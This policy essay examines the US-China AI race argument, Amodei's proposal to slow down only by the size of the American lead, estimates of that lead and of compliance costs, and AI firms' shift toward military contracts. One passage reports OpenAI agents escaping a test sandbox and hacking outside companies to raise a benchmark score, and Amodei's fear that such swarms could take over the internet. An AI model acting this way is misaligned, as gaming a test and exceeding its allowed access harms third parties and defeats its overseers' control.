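Some people who tell the race story seem to believe it. After Aschenbrenner published his 2024 essay on beating China to AGI, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion. He makes money if the world acts on his forecast, but he has also bet heavily on being right. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told potential investors, in a pitch unrelated to safety rules, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead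 for anyone to catch.

The story has also spread well beyond the companies. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Paul Triolo, a critic of the race who wrote The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), thinks policymakers and most think tanks in Washington have accepted the idea. The story has not served every company. Fear of China led to export controls that Nvidia expected to cost it $8 billion in sales in one quarter of 2025. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, officials used the China argument to reject the call.

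Abiri allows for sincere belief as well as self-interest. Psychologists have found a "zero-sum bias", a tendency to see situations as more competitive than they are, which could lead an honest official to the same conclusion as a lobbyist. Companies could then repeat the fear of China whenever it helped them, without having to invent it.

The critics have interests and backers too. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It has also given $30 million to OpenAI and funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that Transformer lists among the apparent influences on Biden's China policy. Its money has therefore gone both to people who promoted the race and to people who call it a fiction.

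The critics also rely on one another, so there are fewer independent sources than publications. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, co-wrote *When the chips are down*, and Responsible Statecraft quotes him as saying that lobbyists talk about China because it works. Abiri cites Ó hÉigeartaigh on Chinese regulation and the companies' motives. The investment figures and the text of China's plans do not depend on any of these people, so they are better evidence than the critics' accounts of why companies talk about China.

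## The case for slowing down only while keeping a lead over China

Anthropic's Dario Amodei believes that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. He also believes that American companies, including his own, are building AI too fast. He tries to reconcile the two by proposing that they slow down, but never by more than their lead over China.

### From speed to pacing

The first half of this position dates from October 2024, when Amodei published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which an alliance of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The alliance would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He thought even a temporary advantage would be worth having.

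After DeepSeek's releases alarmed Washington in January 2025, Amodei wrote that they made export controls "even more existentially important". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quoted the line when it interviewed him. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his reasoning at length. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, both countries would have powerful AI, and China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. Amodei thought this lead might become a lasting one.

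Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls ever since. Chhabra (2025), who speaks for the company on national security, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argued that America mainly needed to avoid squandering its advantage. The right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to CryptoNewz's *Anthropic Outlines 3 Measures to Keep US Ahead of China in AI*. These policies included a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was complaining that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation.

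Amodei was meanwhile writing more about the dangers of haste. According to Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay, he argued that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

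### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The company paused model training. Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

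A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI builds better AI. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, almost half of them from Anthropic, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. OpenAI also backed it as a company, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

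The signers wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Many of the tools would check whether a company or government was keeping a promise to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026) called such tools essential in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, but warned that the science behind them is at an early stage and that nobody knows yet what is technically possible.

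Fear of China remained. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that Amodei was warning in the same weeks about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's.

### The September plan and its sequel

By September Amodei no longer thought a slowdown could wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

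He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, and training would continue throughout. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same continuing access as employees, who could check whether a company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

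The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned part of this into a proposed law. It called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block risky training. Under a "speed limit", a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). The difference gives some idea of how much Amodei thinks a company can slow down on its own before its competitors have to do the same.

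Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and still supported export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that he endorsed three bills on chip controls and argued that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also wanted states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In 2025, OpenAI had asked for relief from both state laws and liability.

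### How much time a lead can buy

The September essay links safety to competition with China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises its rule as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects could pull ahead.

Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, meaning Chinese developers would need eight months at normal speed to reach the present American level. The table shows how long a slowdown could last before China caught up. The last column gives the delay, which is how much later American companies would reach a given level of AI than at normal speed.

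| Chinese speed | American speed | Months until China draws level | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Stopped | 8 | 8 |
| Full | Half | 16 | 8 |
| Three-quarters | Stopped | about 11 | about 11 |
| Three-quarters | Half | 32 | 16 |

While China works at full speed, an eight-month lead lets American companies stop for eight months or work at half speed for sixteen, which is eight months of delay either way. If export controls cut Chinese progress to three-quarters speed, American companies could work at three-quarters speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead. This is why Amodei treats chip controls as part of safety policy, while for Nvidia they mean only lost sales and influence.

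An eight-month lead, though, is too short for the year or two that Amodei wants unless the controls work well. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure would be enough, but American companies would have to use nearly all of it, and a cautious government would want to keep some in reserve. A country that uses up its lead on safety also can't turn it into the lasting advantage that Amodei had in mind in January 2025.

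The example also assumes that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed whatever American companies did. If they depend heavily on distilling American models, as Anthropic says, an American slowdown would slow them too and could safely last longer. But theft of a finished model could eliminate the lead immediately.

Bauschard objects that a "lead" is not one quantity. One country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and working deployments, and a higher benchmark score does not give a country the ability to build drones. This is a fair objection to using a single number of months to decide how far a country can slow down for safety. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, whenever China comes up, that AI might escape human control. That is less fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei's first worry about projects linked to the Communist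 Party is that they will run this risk.

### Beijing hears containment

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think the reply partly reflected China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economic development. Beijing could easily see Amodei's plan as such an attempt, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's supply of chips, and his company has published a paper on how to keep China behind.

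Some Chinese engineers distrust Anthropic. In a blog post that went viral in September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that the most advanced AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, also quotes him saying that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would go on without him. American developers give much the same reason for continuing.

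Americans have made versions of the objection too. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought America was about to gain a lasting advantage.

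Amodei's defenders can answer that rivals have made safety agreements before without becoming friends. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles in 1972 while a Western embargo on advanced technology stayed in force. But those two countries were roughly equal at the time, and Amodei is asking China to slow down while it is behind. His side has better evidence from Xi Jinping's state visit in September, when the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while keeping the export controls in place. A hotline wouldn't slow either side down, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept a limit. Leicht and Singer expect that China's position could change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

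### Officials see regulatory capture

Sacks responded to the September essay the same weekend. He told Amodei, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). When the November proposals came out, he called them regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the proposals had generally met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

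Sacks has a point that Anthropic doesn't need permission to train its next model more slowly, since no law prevents it. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a competitor, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Saunders notes that Congress already had a bill to deal with the antitrust problem, but House leaders had instead scheduled a vote on who pays for electrical substations.

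The charge of capture is harder to assess. Large companies can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, so rules requiring them could protect Anthropic from newcomers. But a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak federal law that replaced state laws and liability, and Amodei has argued for keeping both. That makes capture a less likely explanation for the November proposals, although the details of a bill could change this assessment.

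Some critics on the left share the suspicion but want more regulation. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks, and that the evaluators Amodei first described had no such power behind them. Amodei later called for writing evaluators into law, which partly answers this objection.

### Racing while warning

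On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark, and some people who want AI to develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

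Others had made the charge in September. Mok (2026) reported in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he deplored and preparing to sell shares to the public, and wrote that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale.

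Amodei's defence is what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a successful company's good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best when the company is in front. He admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field, and says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, and that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate.

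Competition with China does little to justify Anthropic's staying at the front. Amodei's rule requires some American company to stay ahead of China, but it doesn't have to be Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped, the American lead would shrink only to whatever lead OpenAI or Google has. To justify staying at the front, Amodei has to show that Anthropic does more to make its American competitors safer than to speed them up, and his evidence for that is mostly his own account of recruiting.

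### What happens to the race argument

Amodei accepts the premises of the race argument but rejects its conclusion. He argues that America can take any measure that slows it down by less than its lead over China.

This considerably weakens the race argument against most of the disputed rules. Disclosure and embedded evaluators take very little time. A 90-day wait would use up at most three of the eight months in the example, and probably fewer, because other work could continue. Anyone who opposes these measures because of China has to explain why the lead is too short to allow for them.

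Amodei's position strengthens the race argument against a long halt. A politician who says that China will overtake America if Congress imposes a moratorium can now quote the industry's best-known advocate of caution. Amodei also undercuts critics who doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since he treats it as settled that China is.

His budget also shrinks whenever China gains ground, no matter how dangerous the models have become. A company that wants to avoid a rule only has to persuade Congress that the lead is nearly gone, and OpenAI was already telling the White House in March 2025 that the lead was narrowing.

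## Would safety rules cost the United States its lead?

The safety laws that California and New York have passed probably reduce American developers' lead over China by a few days. A long halt that bound only American companies could eliminate it. Whether rules between these extremes would eliminate the lead depends on how big it is, and the people who measure it disagree.

### How far behind is China?

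The US government estimates the country's lead at about eight months. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from the models' successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. This puts American and Chinese models on one scale. The lag is the time since American models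 passed the level that Chinese models have now reached.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. They differ from CAISI's figure mostly because the two used different tests. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. CAISI does have an interest in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. But the research group Epoch AI reached a similar answer with its own index, in which Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a gap that ranged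 from four to 14 months.

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

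The Chinese model Kimi K3 still trailed the leading US models. A Substack analysis, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), put it about 1.5 months behind on an index made up mostly of agent tasks and short coding problems. The lag was about five months on Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking, which matters more to national security than web design. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never managed to run code of its own choosing on a target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

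Some widely quoted estimates give the US lead as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the top models, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are a poor measure of the lead in time, because when both countries' models score close to full marks, a difference of 3% could represent a month of progress or a year.

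For released models, the most reasonable estimate of the American lead is four to eight months. The gap may be widening again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so their real lead is probably longer than public tests can measure.

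### The bill for compliance

California's SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers would have needed yearly outside audits and, before training a model, a way to shut it down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new law applies mainly when a company deploys a model. It gives companies 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of SB 1047's 72 hours, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. According to the National Law Review, New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to disclose incidents, such as the theft of a model, and bars them from punishing employees who report serious dangers.

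There are no good figures for what developers spend on complying with these laws, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups called that far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites one executive's guess of up to $815,500 per company, but the executive runs a cryptocurrency payments firm and isn't an expert on these costs. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, whose estimates ran from 280 to 1,140 hours, and warns that official estimates of paperwork are often much too high or much too low.

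*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for a system and up to 17% of development costs. Neither figure is specific to frontier models. €400,000 is 17% of the cost of a project of about €2.4 million, which is tiny by the standards of OpenAI or Google.

Testing costs more than paperwork. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post that favours safety regulation, allows $25 million a year for a company to test whether its models could help someone hack infrastructure or build biological weapons. That is more than its estimate of the combined budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work.

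Suppose a frontier developer spends $10 billion a year. This is an assumption, and a deliberately low one, since the blog post guessed that training GPT-6 alone would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Using the highest figure for each item:

- Quarterly reporting: about $0.8 million
- European compliance: about $0.5 million
- Dangerous-capability tests: $25 million
- Total: about $26 million, or 0.26% of annual spending

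Even this estimate may leave out most of the cost. People at AI companies told Astral Codex Ten that the main burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times the blog's own. Multiplying the estimate here by ten gives 2.6%.

The companies' behaviour also suggests that they can live with such rules. In spring 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic backed an Illinois bill requiring safety reports, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane hoped that similar laws in several big states would amount to a national standard. The companies would presumably have opposed the bill if they expected such laws to make the United States lose the race to China.

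### From money to time

The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that having ten times a rival's computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, multiplying the base-ten logarithm of any change in relative computing power by 12 to 24 months gives the change in the lead. This conversion is crude, but it makes it possible to compare safety rules with other things that affect the lead. The chip figures below are projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reproduced in the blog post.

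| Change | Effect on American computing power | Approximate loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2.6% to costs | 2.5% less for the same money | 4 to 8 days |
| Rules add 17% to costs | 15% less for the same money | 25 to 50 days |
| Chip smuggling continues at its usual rate | Advantage falls from 31 times China's to 10 times | 6 to 12 months |
| China may buy advanced Nvidia chips | Advantage falls from 10 times to about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

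The rows on smuggling and chip sales cover the computing power each country would add in 2026, so those losses would build up gradually. They are still many times larger than the loss from the American safety laws.

The table doesn't include time lost to delayed releases. If a law made a company hold a finished model for a month, the company would lose up to a month however little it spent. The Substack analysis of Kimi K3 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing delays their releases and could add about a month to the measured gap. That figure is a guess, and companies mostly chose to run those tests, but it is much more than eight days.

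Safety measures can also make a model less useful. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it tried commercial AI tools, found that their guardrails blocked defensive work and turned to a Chinese model, The Washington Post reported. The tools' makers had designed those guardrails themselves, but a badly written law could have the same effect.

### What a halt would cost

Each month of a halt would cut the American lead by a month if Chinese companies kept working at full speed. But the estimates of that lead measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now, and a government planning a halt needs to know how long China would take to reach the present American level. The Substack analysis projected that around March 2027 Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. That is a lag of 11 months, with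 a range of roughly nine to 14.

The more Chinese developers rely on the United States, the more a halt there would slow them too. In a post on the forum LessWrong titled *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research.

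Without new American models to learn from, Chinese developers would still have a lot to work with. Brookings describes how a chip shortage has pushed them to make models that need less computing power. But Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. It isn't clear that companies spending so much less would keep up their pace without a leader to copy, so nobody can say how many months the United States could halt before losing its lead.

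### Chips, theft and open models

While officials warned that regulation would help China, the Trump administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there, a chip built to comply with earlier limits, in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. The H200 is older than the chip in the last row of the table, so these sales should reduce America's lead by less than the table suggests.

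Nvidia lobbied for access to the Chinese market, while Anthropic lobbied for tighter export controls. Sacks fought safety regulation but disliked the Biden administration's limits on chip sales. Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep the country dependent on American technology and weaken its incentive to develop its own. Astral Codex Ten replies that Beijing is determined to make its own chips regardless of what it can buy, and would use American chips alongside them. AEI quotes a congressional witness who compared the sales to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race.

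Anyone who thinks that a few months' delay would mean permanent defeat should object to chip sales far more strongly than to SB 53.

Theft could shrink the American lead, because a stolen model gives the thief the results of years of work at once. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and some campaigners want chips that report their location, which would make smuggling harder. These measures could lengthen the lead, possibly by more than the paperwork for safety rules shortens it.

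Open-weight releases, which let anyone download a model, seem to have given China less than one might expect. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 140 when it came out in August 2025, lower than the score of about 145 for a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had released in July. A company that published its best model would give away far more.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China also gains from open models because cheap Chinese models spread through factories and logistics networks, where they generate real-world data that American developers can't easily obtain. American safety laws for frontier developers barely affect that advantage.

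### China regulates too

Since 2023, China has required a security assessment for generative AI services that are open to the public and can influence opinion. Their developers must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard published in 2024, developers must put at least 1,000 questions to the model and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions.

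China's example shows that a country's developers can catch up quickly while the law makes them test before release. Chinese companies might still have moved faster without the testing, as Baidu's six-month delay suggests.

China's rules are also only loosely comparable to American proposals. Chinese regulators mainly check for forbidden political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The rules cover services offered to the public, so a developer can keep training its next model while it waits for approval. They also don't seem to prevent dangerous uses. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. China's experience is therefore good evidence against the claim that any compulsory testing would make a country lose the race, but weak evidence about how burdensome it would be to test models for biological weapons or loss-of-control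 risks.

### Missing measurements

Both sides are arguing from estimates of paperwork because they lack the most useful figure, the number of days SB 53 has delayed a release. Developers could work it out from their own records, and a regulator could ask them for it.

Two other gaps in the evidence matter to anyone who wants rules that go beyond disclosure. Outsiders do not know how much of China's progress comes from distillation and other borrowing, so they cannot predict how much China would slow down if American companies did. There is also no reliable public count of the total number of advanced chips that have reached China through approved sales and smuggling. If that number is large, Washington may already have given up more of the lead than the country would lose under any safety law being discussed.

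## From bans on military use to classified contracts

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta banned military use of their AI models, and Google had a standing promise not to build AI for weapons. By May 2026, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and Meta had opened its models to American defence contractors. The companies had set the old limits themselves, so they could remove them without a vote in any legislature.

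Most of the limits were in usage policies, the contract terms that state what an AI company's models may not be used for. A company can rewrite its usage policy overnight. When companies did, they often said that democracies had to lead in AI, and sometimes they named China.

### OpenAI: from "military and warfare" to drone defence

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The new policy told users not to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as one example of prohibited harm. The ban on weapons remained, but an army could now use ChatGPT for logistics or paperwork.

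OpenAI said that it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One executive added that people thought the old ban ruled out uses most of them would welcome, such as preventing suicide among veterans, and nobody at OpenAI mentioned China.

In December 2024, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve American defences against drones. In their announcement, the companies warned that the United States could lose its technological edge in an accelerating race with China, and Altman spoke of upholding "democratic values". OpenAI said the project complied with its policy because it was defensive, but that is a generous reading of a ban on developing weapons, since a system that shoots down drones is a weapon.

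### Meta: an exemption for one side

Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but the licence forbade using them for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 Meta exempted American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, from the ban. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model.

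Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that America and "the wider democratic world" would benefit if American open models beat those from China and elsewhere. Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, so its ban on military use had mostly restrained organisations that take licences seriously, such as American defence contractors. The exemption let those organisations use the models, but it didn't change what Chinese military researchers could do with them.

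### Google: from a list of banned uses to general principles

In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon drone project, Google pledged not to build weapons or other technologies meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that broke international norms. In February 2025 it deleted these commitments and instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

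Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They did not name China. OpenAI had published a very similar sentence the previous October.

The new wording is much harder to hold Google to, because lawyers can argue for years about whether a use of force respects international law, while an outsider can often tell whether a company is building a weapon.

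### Anthropic: exceptions, then Claude Gov

Anthropic loosened its rules in stages. In June 2024 it allowed selected government agencies to analyse foreign intelligence with its model, Claude, but still forbade weapons design and malicious cyber operations. That November it joined Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put Claude into secure government systems, as R&D World reported. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

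By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and kill targets without a human decision.

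Anthropic's reasons relied heavily on the need to defend democracies. Amodei set out his "entente strategy" in October 2024, and in February 2026 he wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He has argued this more fully than any other AI chief executive, although Anthropic made its first exceptions four months before the October essay.

### Four awards and a much smaller payment

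On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO (2025)). The office's head, Doug Matty, said AI would help "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". xAI, which later became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, had released its first model less than two years earlier.

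A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can pay, and the amount it has committed may be far less. According to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI when it signed the award, and the total was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, or 1% of the advertised ceiling.

The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage" or help with military decisions. Under the contracts, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for AI. The companies would advise it on strategy, run simulated crises with officials and forecast the risks of future models. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI.

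These provisions could let the companies make the race argument to officials in private. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts tend to stress "self-beneficial skewed risks such as a purported AI arms race". The released pages do not show what the companies told officials, but a supplier has a conflict of interest when it advises a customer on how dangerous it would be to fall behind.

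At this point, the Pentagon did not object to usage policies. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then a contract worth up to $200 million, while both of the company's usage limits were in force.

### The "any lawful use" memorandum

In a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War (2026)) on January 9, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave them 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the company's own policy forbids it. Hegseth did not publish the wording of the clause, according to LexBlog.

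Hegseth justified the order by writing that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins". The memorandum refers to "adversaries" and an "AI arms race" but never names China. Hegseth also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what people intend. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not written into statute.

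Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This is nearly a textbook case of securitization. Corporate executives had cited the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI companies, and Hegseth used it to argue against the companies' own rules.

The clause matters because the law allows a lot. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. A Pentagon directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it. A promise to stay within the law therefore restricts the military's use of autonomous weapons very little.

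The Pentagon has a stronger case on who should decide how the government uses AI. Defence officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reports that they mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, "particularly during a technological race with China". They also feared that a supplier might raise objections at a critical moment. The public can't vote out a chief executive as it can a president, and an army would not want to negotiate with a software company during an operation. These reasons would be just as strong if China had no AI.

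### The terms the companies accepted

xAI accepted "all lawful purposes" in February 2026. OpenAI signed on February 27, after Anthropic had refused to drop its last two limits, and Google followed in the spring. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model. Their technology could now run on networks that handle secret and more highly classified data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were still finalising details, and that the Pentagon did not state what it was paying.

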